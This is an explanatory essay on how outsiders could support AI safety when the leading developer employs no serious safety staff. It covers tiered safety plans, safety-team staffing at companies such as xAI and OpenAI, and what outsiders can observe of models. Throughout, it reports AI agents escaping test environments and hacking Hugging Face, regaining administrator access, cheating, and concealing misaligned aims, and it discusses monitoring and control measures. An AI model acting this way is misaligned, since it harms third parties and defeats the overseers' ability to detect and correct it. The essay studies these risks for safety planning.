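# AI safety work by outsiders when the leading developer employs no serious safety staff

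## The bottom tier of AI safety planning

Plans for keeping advanced AI safe usually depend on somebody inside the company that builds it. The bottom tier of planning covers the case where the company with the most capable AI in the world has nobody working seriously on keeping it under human control, and no government restrains the company. Everyone who worries about the danger works elsewhere, at a university, an independent institute, a government office without the relevant powers, a campaign group, or a rival company with weaker systems. These outsiders have no authority inside the leading company and no say in how it trains its next model, even if they know more about AI safety than anyone it employs.

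Their worry starts with misalignment, which means an AI system pursuing aims that its developers and users did not intend. Developers train a modern AI system by rewarding some outputs and discouraging others, but they cannot simply inspect it afterwards to see what aims it has learned. Some failures are obvious, as in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing used unknown software flaws to break out of their test environment and hack another company, Hugging Face. Other failures might stay hidden. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, now directs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), he argues that a capable system that understands its own situation might recognise that its aims differ from its developers' and conceal this until it no longer needs to. Researchers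 call such a system a schemer. A schemer and a well-aligned system could behave alike in an ordinary test, so telling them apart takes people with time, access and some suspicion.

The planners most want to avoid AI takeover, in which AI systems gain decisive control over the future against human wishes. Everyone might die, or people might live on without the power to decide anything important. In the default path that Kokotajlo describes, AI systems gain power without a sudden revolt. Companies automate their own research and put AI systems in charge of the data centres where it happens. Then they and the government bring AI systems into weapons development and robot factories because they fear China will do so first. Misaligned systems in that position would have little reason to keep hiding their misalignment.

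### Plans sorted by political will

How far anyone can reduce these risks depends partly on technique and partly on how much trouble the people in charge are willing to take. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, sorted plans into five tiers, A to E, each needing less political will than the one before. The lead times below come from a machine-written abstract of the post in an online catalogue, so the wording is not Greenblatt's.

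Under Plan A, strong international cooperation stretches the approach to very powerful AI over about ten years and pays for extensive safety work. Under Plan B, the US government secures one to three years of lead time for the same purpose. Under Plan C, the leading company spends its own lead of two to nine months on misalignment and aims for a quick and possibly "janky" handoff. Under Plan D, a small team inside a mostly uninterested company uses a limited share of its computing power to get research out of the AI systems and to prepare a handoff that might plausibly be safe. (In a handoff, people deliberately pass work and decisions to AI systems that they have some reason to trust. A takeover transfers control without their consent.)

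Under Plan E, there is almost no dedicated safety effort, and the estimated risk of takeover is highest. The abstract lists ways to use time, computing power and AI systems for tiers A to D, but for E it lists only increasing political will, which amounts to advice on getting out of E. Greenblatt's title leaves out Plan E, and according to the abstract, most effort should go into advancing Plans C and D.

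Nine months earlier, his colleague Buck Shlegeris (2025) had described four regimes in *Ten people on the inside*, based on the resources and commitment an AI company might bring to misalignment. The most careful is the "safety case" regime, named after the structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The developer wants less than a 1% chance that its AI systems escape in the first year of deployment, and less than 5% even if a system tries hard to subvert the safety measures. Shlegeris doubts that companies under competitive pressure will hold themselves to this. In the "rushed reasonable developer" regime, the company means well but is too rushed to err on the side of caution. In the "rushed unreasonable developer" regime, it is incompetent at safety measures and unwilling to put much effort into them. In the "existential war" regime, the developer is indifferent between AI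 takeover and defeat by an enemy, so it accepts far more risk.

### From ten concerned employees to none

Shlegeris's "Ten people on the inside" describes ten people who take misalignment seriously and work for a rushed, unreasonable developer. The company makes token statements about AI risk in general but does not take misalignment seriously, least of all the possibility of schemers. The ten have little political capital, and the company keeps them only as long as letting them carry on is easier than firing them. This scenario is close to what Greenblatt later called Plan D.

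Shlegeris gives the ten the same three jobs that a responsible company would have. They can gather concrete evidence of risk, in the hope of making the company more willing to act. They can implement safety measures that make escape and other serious trouble less likely. They can also do alignment research, aimed at producing a model that people would be as comfortable as possible deferring to. All of this work has to require few resources and stay out of colleagues' way. The same limits apply to any technique an outsider might offer.

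Without the ten safety staff, nobody at the company has the job of putting outside safety work to use. Suppose that a university group publishes a tool that reads the logs of a company's AI agents and flags suspicious actions. Someone with access to the company's systems has to install it, adapt it to agents and software that differ from the inventors', and test it on the newest internal model, which no outsider has seen. When the tool flags something, an employee has to read the alert, judge it, and report it to someone who can act. Even if the tool is excellent and free, it sits unused at a bottom-tier company unless an employee with other priorities happens to want it. Shlegeris hoped that the many concerned people outside would "force-multiply" the ten inside, but a bottom-tier company has no such staff for them to help.

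The size of the loss depends on how much the ten could have done, which readers of the post disputed at length. One commenter thought that almost anything useful would disrupt other people's work, but granted that the team could probably monitor internal AI use after the fact. The same commenter guessed that the ten would have 0.3% of the company's computing power, rather than the 3% Shlegeris had imagined, but said a team could do useful safety work even with that. Someone replied that the commenter was generalising from Google, whose production systems are more complicated than most. Another reader suggested three reasons the ten might fail even at tasks that require little from the company. The company might isolate its teams from one another. It might conclude that people who worry about misalignment cause trouble, and stop hiring them. Or AI might automate so much of the work that a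 tiny trusted group could run the important project in secret.

These arguments rest on experience and guesswork, but they affect where the bottom tier begins. If the sceptics are right, a company with ten worried employees can be in much the same position as a company with none. The best-supported benefit of having such employees is that they can act as witnesses. Someone who cannot install safety measures may still notice that something is wrong and tell somebody, and one commenter suggested whistleblowing and anonymous leaks for this situation. Only the secret project rules this out as well.

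A company can also go from ten safety staff to none without deciding to. Shlegeris has talked to many people who left leading AI companies because they thought their employer wasn't cautious enough. In his experience, most left because the work was unpleasant and they expected to do better research elsewhere. He usually advises against leaving a company that has very few safety staff, though it depends on the person's skills. The advice makes sense given the argument above. If the leading company's last safety researcher leaves to become the hundredth at an independent institute, outside research grows a little, but the company loses its means of using it.

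### One irresponsible leader or several irresponsible equals

Shlegeris thinks the right response depends on whether a careless company is well ahead of the others or level with them. In the "some irresponsible equals" case, several companies deploy powerful AI at the same time and at least some of them are careless. The careful companies can then use their own strong systems to produce research that benefits everybody. Concerned staff at a careless company should leave that research to others and concentrate on stopping their own employer from causing a catastrophe.

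In the "irresponsible leader" scenario, the careful companies are behind. Shlegeris suggests that they should perhaps prioritize safety research that the leader can adopt over reducing the risks from their own products, because a lagging company can make its weaker system very safe without reducing the main danger, which comes from the leader's system.

The bottom tier is the irresponsible-leader case without the ten employees. Rival companies become outsiders, with far more computing power and experience than a university department but no more authority over the leader. They may not even know they are behind. A commenter on the post pointed out that one company can hardly be sure another is far ahead, since important information about capabilities is likely to stay private. A careful company could therefore keep improving its own safeguards because it believes it is level with the leader,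 when exporting them would do more good.

### What lies below Plan D in *AI 2040*

The most detailed set of plans to date is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published on 9 July 2026 and written by six authors, including Greenblatt and Kokotajlo. It describes a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow down and superintelligence (AI that outperforms the best humans at everything) arrives in 2040. *AI 2040* recommends this course, called Plan A, and sketches four alternatives, B, C, D and S. The letters resemble Greenblatt's, but their meanings differ slightly.

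| Plan | Meaning in Greenblatt's 2025 scheme | Meaning in the 2026 scenario |
|---|---|---|
| A | International cooperation, about ten years | Verified US–China slowdown with open research |
| B | US government secures one to three years | US sabotages Chinese AI to widen its lead |
| C | Leading company spends a lead of months | US side gives up part of its lead for safety |
| D | Small concerned team inside the company | Race at nearly full speed, with at least 1% of resources on safety |
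| E | Almost no dedicated effort | Less than 1% of resources on safety |
| S | Not in the scheme | Indefinite halt to frontier development |

Most accounts of the scenario include no plan below Plan D. Kokotajlo places Plan D at one extreme of the range and describes it as "do nothing" or "default". Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026) gives one line to each of the five plans and lists none below D. The table's entry for Plan E relies on Hamamoto's (2026) account of a supplement by Eli Lifland, who, like Kokotajlo, is one of the six authors. Hamamoto wrote the article, *What Is AI 2040?*, with the help of AI, and it appears on a Japanese consultancy's site. It says that Lifland reserves Plan D for projects that devote at least 1% of their resources to safety and calls anything less "Plan E".

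In this work, the bottom tier has a name and a threshold but no scenario. The alternatives to Plan A are generally not developed in much detail. Kokotajlo wrote in an AI Futures Project forum thread that he had gone into less detail on the short scenarios and let them trail off without a definite outcome. Larsen (2026), in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, adds that nobody has publicly worked through any rival proposal as a scenario in nearly as much depth as Plan A, and that a plan without such a test is more likely to contain hidden difficulties. That warning applies with some force to the bottom tier, since it lacks even a short scenario.

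The two definitions of Plan E can also disagree. Greenblatt's depends on whether anyone is making a dedicated effort, while Lifland's depends on a share of resources. Ten employees with 3% of the computing power are in Plan D under both definitions. If the same ten had the sceptical commenter's 0.3%, and resources were measured by computing power, they would still be in Plan D under Greenblatt's definition but in Plan E under Lifland's.

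Whether the bottom tier deserves more attention than this is debatable. Shlegeris thought that safety planning focused too much on responsible developers with comfortable leads, and that more work on pessimistic cases would be useful at the margin. The 2026 scenario seems to reflect a similar view of what is likely. Hamamoto reports that all five contributors who gave estimates rated Plan D, one step above E, the most probable path. But a commenter on Shlegeris's post observed that plans differ greatly in how much good they could do, so a person's best choice may be a plan that helps only in a minority of futures. That is a fair reason to put most effort into the higher tiers, but a weaker reason to ignore the lowest one, because much of what outsiders could prepare for a company with no safety staff would work even better at a company with ten.

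### What remains for outsiders

Detailed advice on reducing the risk is often written for the serious safety staff that a bottom-tier company lacks. For example, Redwood Research's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* is a playbook for an imaginary responsible developer called Magma, and its author notes that it does not directly apply to governments, nonprofits or external researchers. Outsiders would have a definite job in the top tier. Kokotajlo told Axios, in *First look* (2026), that AI companies should be open about everything except the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, so that outside groups can "check the AI company's homework". A bottom-tier company has not promised this openness.

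Outsiders can still act in four ways. They can study the leading company's models, as far as its products and publications allow, and share what they find. They can invent and publish safety techniques cheap enough for a company with no interest in safety to adopt. They can use pressure from customers, investors, the press, courts and legislatures to make the company care more about safety. And they can build defences in the rest of society, such as more secure software and better protection against engineered diseases, which limit the harm from AI even if the company never changes.

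## What counts as having no serious safety staff

A company can employ many people with "safety" in their job titles and still have nobody working to keep its AI under human control. Whether it belongs in the bottom tier depends on what those people do and how much they can affect. Employees count as serious safety staff if they pass four tests, on their job, model access, computing power and influence over decisions.

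To count as serious safety staff, employees must work on loss of control. Many safety employees instead try to stop a chatbot from producing sexual images, helping with crimes or embarrassing the company. Their work can prevent real harm, but it mostly deals with what users ask a model to do. Loss of control comes from what a model does unasked, such as hiding its aims or breaking out of a test environment. In a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Chinese developer Z.ai reported a Safety Center with at least ten technical staff. Z.ai has as many safety staff as the company Shlegeris imagined, but it described their mission as immediate product safety, including work against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's restrictions).

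The staff also need access to the models and training runs, including new models that only employees can use. OpenAI's answers to the same survey give examples of what this access makes possible. The company monitors its standard internal coding agents with a system that checks whole conversations, including the model's written reasoning, and sends an alert when an agent may have acted against a user's intent. OpenAI also found and corrected a mistake in training, where it had accidentally graded the written reasoning of some released models. Researchers try to avoid such grading because it could teach a model to disguise what it is doing. Someone who saw only the finished product would have had little chance of finding the mistake.

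Monitoring and alignment experiments use computing power, so the safety staff need a share they can count on. OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured to its Superalignment team, which was supposed to work out how to build smarter-than-human AI safely. A commenter on *Ten people on the inside* wrote that the company later broke this promise. An announced budget is therefore weak evidence that a team can run the experiments it needs.

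Finally, the staff must be able to change or delay a decision. They meet this test if they sometimes get a launch postponed or a training method changed when they ask for it. Outsiders rarely learn about such requests, which makes this the hardest test to apply. This standard is more useful than requiring a veto, which would be too strict. The Index's reviewers noted that OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the evidence on dangerous capabilities before a release. They could not tell which body at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, could stop a deployment without the executives' agreement. If a veto were required, both companies might land in the bottom tier despite years of safety research.

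### Why headcount misleads

The number of safety staff is a poor guide to how much computing power they would get, as the dispute over Shlegeris's ten employees shows. Both sides started from 1% of the company's computing power, because ten people would make up 1% of about 1,000 researchers. One commenter had persuaded Shlegeris to raise the estimate to 3%, because some of what the ten wanted would also look reasonable to colleagues for other reasons. The sceptic lowered it to 0.3%, because safety teams usually need less computing power than teams that train models, and a company that doubts the value of safety work will give it less.

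Who the ten people are also matters. The sceptic expected ten randomly chosen safety researchers to achieve little, but thought a well-chosen ten might achieve something. The commenter who favoured 3% agreed that some of the ten would need more hustle and political skill than safety researchers usually have.

Companies seldom publish how many safety staff they employ. The Index survey included a question about the size of each company's technical safety teams. Z.ai gave a figure, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta described or named their teams without saying how many people work in them.

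### How the AI Safety Index grades companies

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its July 2026 Index, the fourth, covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. One area, "existential safety", is readiness for extreme risks from AI that could match or exceed human abilities. The institute collected public documents, news reports and test results up to 3 June and sent each company 35 questions. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai replied.

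Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew about. They judged against a fixed standard instead of ranking the companies, and decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each area, then averaged the area grades to get each company's overall grade.

| Company | Overall grade (score out of 4.3) | Existential safety | Evidence on safety staff |
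|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | D+ | Several teams, including alignment and interpretability |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | D+ | Eight listed subteams and projects |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | D | Substantial record of safety research |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | F | Named alignment, preparedness and security teams |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | At least ten technical staff on product safety |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | Work split between model team and security team |
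| xAI | F (0.65) | F | No evidence of a meaningful safety team |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | No team on record |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | No team on record |

The overall grade is a poor guide to staffing because it also reflects how models score on benchmarks of harmful behaviour, whether companies watermark AI output, and whether they endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe. The existential safety grade is a better guide, since it covers internal monitoring and technical research. But six companies get an F, so the grade does not distinguish Meta, which names an alignment team, from xAI, for which the reviewers found no real team. The institute also acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies claim and struggles to tell a company that discloses little from one that does little.

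### xAI

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of the Grok chatbot, comes closest to a known case of a large developer without serious safety staff. In February 2026 it lost two cofounders and at least six other researchers within a few weeks, as Nolan (2026), in *X-odus*, reported for Fortune. One of the cofounders was Jimmy Ba, who had led both research and safety. A former employee told The Verge, in *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?*, that the company had let its safety team go and now did little or no safety review of its models. The article also quotes the verdict "Safety is a dead org at xAI." According to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*, a former employee said that Musk regarded safety measures as censorship and had deliberately pushed for a less restricted model.

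Musk, by contrast, described some of the departures as part of a restructuring to "improve speed of execution". MEXC's *Everyone's job is safety* (2026) reported that he answered the criticism by saying that safety was everyone's job. He added that Tesla and SpaceX make very safe cars and rockets without a safety team.

Musk is right that a separate safety department may have no power, and a department without power would fail the fourth test. But engineers usually find out when a car or a rocket fails. They would get no such warning from a scheming model, and an engineer with a product to ship is unlikely to check for scheming unprompted, even with full access to the model.

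Most complaints about xAI concern sexual images and other content, so they are only indirect evidence about work on loss of control. The former employees are also anonymous. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) describes a lawsuit by a named engineer, Devin Kim, who alleges that xAI fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present safety concerns to its leaders. As far as the reporting shows, no court has tested his claim yet.

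The Index's reviewers also found that xAI's published risk framework, dated August 2025, names nobody with authority to make decisions under it and sets up no oversight body. The company did not answer the institute's survey, for the first time since the Index began. On this evidence, xAI probably fails the first test and almost certainly fails the fourth, although an outsider cannot rule out a few worried engineers doing what safety work they can.

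### DeepSeek and Meta

Much less is known about DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose released models outsiders have tested at length. It has published no safety framework of its own and did not answer the survey. It has signed Chinese industry commitments from 2025 that ask companies to assign clear responsibility for security incidents and to tell the public about a model's limits and risks. The Index's reviewers gave Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud slightly better marks for having dedicated safety teams but did not credit DeepSeek with one.

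DeepSeek very likely has employees who do some safety work, because Chinese law requires AI services to file details of their algorithms, assess security before launch and label AI-made content. But according to the Future of Life Institute, no binding national rule in China explicitly addresses the risks of frontier AI, so an employee could do everything the law requires without working on loss of control. DeepSeek's position is therefore unknown. Neither DeepSeek nor the French developer Mistral answered the survey, but this doesn't prove that either company has no safety staff.

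Meta has told outsiders more. In its survey answer, it names a team for preparedness, red teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment, as well as an AI security team. In a framework published in April 2026, it lists a Director of Alignment and Risk among the people who receive employees' reports, and promises to describe how its models should behave, including that they should accept being shut down. If these descriptions are accurate, Meta passes the first test. The Index gives little information about the safety staff's computing power or access to training, and its findings on their influence are more discouraging. The reviewers pointed out that the framework gives Meta's board no power over deployment decisions, and they criticised the company for enforcing an agreement that stops a former employee from disparaging it. Meta seems to have safety staff, but their standing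 is uncertain, which would put it nearer to Plan D than to the bottom tier.

### OpenAI's dissolved and merged teams

OpenAI has closed or reorganised several safety teams, but some of these closures matter more than others. It disbanded Superalignment in May 2024. John Schulman, a cofounder who led its alignment work, left that August, and its safety lead Lilian Weng left in November, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*. The Italian news agency Adnkronos, in *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*, also lists a team called AGI Readiness among the losses. Early in 2026 OpenAI broke up its mission alignment team and moved its seven employees elsewhere. The team promoted the company's stated mission of benefiting humanity, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Under the first test, the company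 lost little or no work on loss of control by breaking it up.

The Preparedness team had the more important job of assessing whether OpenAI's models could cause catastrophes, including by escaping control, and designing ways to contain them. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, a few weeks after the company's agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI denied this. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI preparedness team* that the two sides agree on much of what happened. Senior staff in existing teams now handle biological, cyber and other risks, and OpenAI says the research leaders for these risks all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Nobody appears to have lost a job. The two sides disagree about whether this arrangement still amounts to a Preparedness team.

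The four tests depend more on what the staff can do than on the team's name. The same people may still have the same access and computing power, but they may have lost some influence. Constantin notes that no single team now sees the whole picture, and a worrying result in one subject may carry less weight on its own. The team's former head, Dylan Scandinaro, stayed at OpenAI to work on AI that improves itself, a subject closely tied to loss of control.

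OpenAI therefore still has serious safety staff, but a description of them can quickly go out of date. OpenAI's answers to the Index named Johannes Heidecke as one of two leaders of its safety research and listed Preparedness among the teams. By mid-August Heidecke had left, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026), and the company was arguing with a newspaper about whether Preparedness existed.

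### Whether the bottom tier exists now

The strongest models of autumn 2026 come from companies that employ people to work on loss of control. In November, Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* described Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 as a tool for the hardest tasks and noted that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched it on one broad measure of capability and came three points behind on another. Google also had new models. All three companies get poor marks for existential safety, and the Index's reviewers found that none had a credible plan for controlling much more capable systems. But a company with an inadequate plan and staff trying to improve it is better placed than one with no such staff.

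The bottom tier therefore describes a possible future leader, and there are at least three ways to get one.

A less careful company could overtake the leading developer. Meta released its Muse Wonder model in October 2026, and Mowshowitz reported in *AI #190* that some of its benchmark results were excellent, though he distrusted how Meta presented them and thought it was too early to judge. xAI and DeepSeek looked further from the lead earlier in the year. Former xAI employees complained that Grok was failing to catch up, and dropping safety work had not visibly put the company ahead. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten of the public leaderboard that the institute used when it chose companies for its Index in April.

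If a careless company took the lead, the others might become less careful too. The Index's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if a model became too dangerous, and that some of the revised promises depend on what competitors do. Axios, in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), took the findings as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have a durable replacement.

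The leader could also dismiss its safety staff or stop listening to them. The accounts of xAI suggest that a company can do this within months. OpenAI's history shows that the change can be hard to see from outside, since a reorganisation may or may not reduce what people can do. In October, Mowshowitz reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers without a good explanation. Three dismissals don't put a company with many safety researchers in the bottom tier, but they may make the others less willing to object. By early December, however, OpenAI had announced that it would allow what Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, called "at least some form of embedded evaluators", outside testers who work within the company. They might notice if OpenAI's own safety staff lost their access, but they might not be able to do anything about it.

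The last possibility is that a small group inside the company goes ahead without the safety staff. The commenter on Shlegeris's post who called this a "company-inside-the-company" thought leaders might do it because they feared leaks or wanted to seize power. It could also happen without a plan. Another commenter argued that information flows badly in any fast-moving organisation of more than a thousand people unless it works hard to prevent this. The safety staff might never hear about the most capable model. They would keep their jobs, computing budget and seats in meetings about public releases, and the company could go on earning the best grades in the Index. But they would fail the test of access for that model, and an outsider looking at the company's list of safety teams would see no change.

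## What outsiders can observe, from published documents to model weights

Outsiders who want to know whether the leading company's AI is under control have to start with what the company lets them see, which may be only a few documents and a chatbot. Some companies have let independent researchers read internal records and interview staff, but a company with no serious safety staff has little reason to invite them.

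| What outsiders can see | Questions it can help to answer | Questions it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Public documents | What the company promises, and whether its argument for safety holds together | Whether the facts behind the argument are true |
| The released product, through its inputs and outputs | Whether it refuses dangerous requests, and how it acts in situations that testers can imitate | What the model does without safeguards, or when it can tell a test from real use |
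| Model weights | What happens inside the model as it answers, and what it can do once someone removes its safeguards | Why training produced the behaviour |
| Training data and code | Whether training rewarded bad behaviour, and whether the model had seen the test answers | How the company uses its newest models |
| Training runs and internal use | Whether unreleased models misbehave, and how fast they are improving | Anything that the records missed |

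### Public documents

METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems could cause catastrophes, reviewed parts of two Anthropic risk reports in 2026. In the February report, Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR also had some unpublished material, but an outsider can often find a gap in an argument by reading it closely.

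Checking a developer's factual claims takes more access. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's August report, and they called their review relatively lightweight. METR also had extensive internal data when it reviewed another section of the same report, in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but they thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A reader of the public report would have had little basis for that second judgement, because most evidence on how much AI speeds up a company's research stays inside the company.

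### Black-box access

Anyone with an account usually has black-box access, meaning they can send inputs to a model and read its outputs but can't see how it works inside. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least this much access, because it provides concrete evidence about the actual system. Auditors can repeat a question many times, choose new questions as they go, and use the same tests on models with different designs. They can find out whether a product refuses to help with a weapon and how often a reworded request gets past the refusal.

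Hidden aims are harder to find by testing a model's behaviour. A tester can run the same task twice, once with signs that it is a test and once with signs of real use. A difference in behaviour is important evidence, but a model that behaves the same both times may be consistent or may have recognised both tasks as tests.

A product can also behave differently from the model underneath it. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of how often a model tries to break into the infrastructure around it during a hacking exercise. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. This is good news for ChatGPT users, but it makes the tendency hard for outsiders to detect. If a model misbehaved in one run in 50 without these additions, it might do so in fewer than one in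 5,000 with them, and a tester who made 500 attempts would probably never see it happen.

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) describes further obstacles. A developer could show testers one version of a model and sell another. To find out the most a model can do, testers need a version without safeguards, which the developer has good reason to hold back. Testers also need to keep their questions secret, because a company that sees them could train its next model on them. For this reason, the testers who ran the ARC-AGI benchmark on OpenAI's o3 model used only a "semi-private" set of questions and held back the fully secret one. Bucknall and colleagues call this a mutual privacy problem, since each side needs information that the other wants to keep private.

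### Model weights

Some developers publish open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues for this deeper kind of access. Citing that paper, Bucknall and colleagues explain that someone who can see inside a model can use more powerful tests and run some ordinary tests more efficiently, for instance by automating the search for inputs that make the model misbehave.

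Researchers with the weights can record a model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. They might train a small classifier to distinguish the activations behind honest answers from those behind dishonest ones. If it works on new cases, it could flag a lie that a reader would believe. But the classifier may have learned some other difference between the two sets of answers, such as topic or tone, and researchers can train it only on kinds of dishonesty they know how to produce.

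Researchers who have the weights can also retrain the model to stop refusing requests and then measure what it can do. The developer can't watch these experiments, close the researchers' accounts or swap the model halfway through. However, researchers can learn little from the weights alone about how the model came to behave as it does.

### Training data and code

Training data can change what a test result means. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of GPT-4, an older OpenAI model that could draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for describing diagrams. This is less impressive if the training data contained many such drawings, as it may have.

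Training records can also help explain misbehaviour. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack had trained during a period when agents could leave each other messages and reach the internet, which OpenAI had not intended. It later did both in a test. The early experience may well have contributed, but an outsider with only the weights would not have known to look for it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes proposals under which investigators would search training data for similar incidents and might also run ablation tests, which remove part of the data to find out how it affected the model.

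Developers rarely allow this, partly because rivals could copy the training methods and model designs that save them money. Bucknall and colleagues cite an estimate that better designs halve the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. Training data may also contain personal information, or copyrighted work that could expose the company to lawsuits.

### Training runs and internal use

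A company's newest models stay internal for months before outsiders can use them, if they ever can. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on 11 weeks of research using internal data and staff interviews. It found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that much of the speedup came from three recent models that the company had not released. In informal polls, staff using the best of these models estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, but such polls are weak evidence of the actual gain.

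In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz argued that someone looking only at public models could still have made a case that progress had not sped up, apart from one jump with Claude Mythos. The scores of the unreleased internal models made that case untenable.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR similar access to their most capable internal models for a May 2026 report, which documented 44 incidents of AI agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions. METR (2026) rated the incidents by how far the agent knowingly overstepped its task and what it did to hide this.

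Most outsiders still see only what the investigators are allowed to publish. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its conclusions about AI research. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but he thinks that explaining exactly what drove the speedup would show other developers how to go faster. He may be right, but the redactions leave everyone else relying on METR's judgement.

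### Contracts and legal protection

Researchers who want internal records have to accept the developer's conditions. Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review by Jurkovic and colleagues, but it redacted nothing and they kept all their conclusions. For the November assessment, METR secured the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended on it. Without this modest right, readers could not tell a complete report from one missing its most important evidence.

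Uninvited testers have no such agreement. They use the product under the developer's terms of service, and the developer can close their accounts if it dislikes their work. If they probe the developer's servers as well as its model, they may break laws against hacking, such as the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Schneier (2026) asked in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* why nobody was charging OpenAI under that law. An independent tester whose agent broke into another company could not count on the same leniency.

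A legal safe harbour would protect testers from lawsuits and bans for research done in good faith. A developer can promise this voluntarily, but a bottom-tier developer has little reason to, so its critics would probably need the protection in law.

### Reasoning from an open model to a closed leader

Outsiders can avoid the developer's conditions by studying an open-weight model and drawing conclusions from it about the leader's closed model. Suppose researchers find that an open model hides its mistakes from users. To conclude that the leader's model probably does too, they must assume that the developers trained the two models in similar ways, that the models have similar capabilities, and that models alike in these respects fail in similar ways.

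Capability is the easiest of these to check. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, combines many benchmarks into a capabilities index. In May 2026, it estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on the index, about the same as the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's earlier estimate was three months and about 7 points.

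How far open-weight models lag behind the leader's models depends on the skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months for cyber capabilities and about seven months for a test of reasoning about photos of furniture assembly. The leader may also have unreleased models, as Anthropic did when METR visited, in which case the open models would be further behind than a comparison of released models suggests.

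Even if the lag were zero, open and closed models might behave differently. Epoch measures the lag by how long ago a closed model reached an open model's current score. The score measures how well a model does on a set of tasks, not whether it would cheat when a task proved impossible or conceal what it had done. Two developers could reach the same score after rewarding quite different habits in training.

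Behaviour can vary even among one company's models. In its technical report, OpenAI distinguishes an internal model that later regained administrator access to company systems from Astra, its next planned release. The two came from the same family but had different post-training, the later stage of training "where much of a model's behavior is shaped". If post-training matters that much within a family, outsiders need to know about it before comparing models from different companies. A leading developer with closed models usually keeps its post-training secret, so outsiders cannot check the premise that the models were trained similarly.

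The premise that similar models fail in similar ways is better supported. METR's 44 incidents came from several companies, and Anthropic has reported agents escaping their test environments to cheat, much as OpenAI's did. Some failures therefore seem to come from methods that developers share. A failure in an open model is a good reason to look for the same failure in the leader's model, and researchers can develop the test on the open model. Finding no failure in the open model is much less useful, because the leader's model may have been trained differently or be capable of things the open model is not. The same limits apply when people use the many outside tests of DeepSeek's released models to judge a closed leader.

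### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026, reports that an autonomous AI system broke into part of the company's infrastructure and gained access to internal data and credentials. Hugging Face could work out what the attacker had done from a log of more than 17,000 actions, but it did not know which model was responsible, or even whether it was a commercial model with its restrictions bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight one.

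Hugging Face's staff first tried to read the log with commercial AI models, but the models refused because the log was full of real attack commands. The staff then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, and ran it on their own computers.

Later in July, Hugging Face published a longer timeline, which Schneier quotes. It covered about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, reconstructed from logs that Hugging Face recovered from an outside machine the attacker used as a base. The company inferred that the agent had been trying to steal the answers to a hacking test. By then OpenAI had contributed to the analysis (Fortune, 2026), so the timeline does not reliably show what a victim can discover alone.

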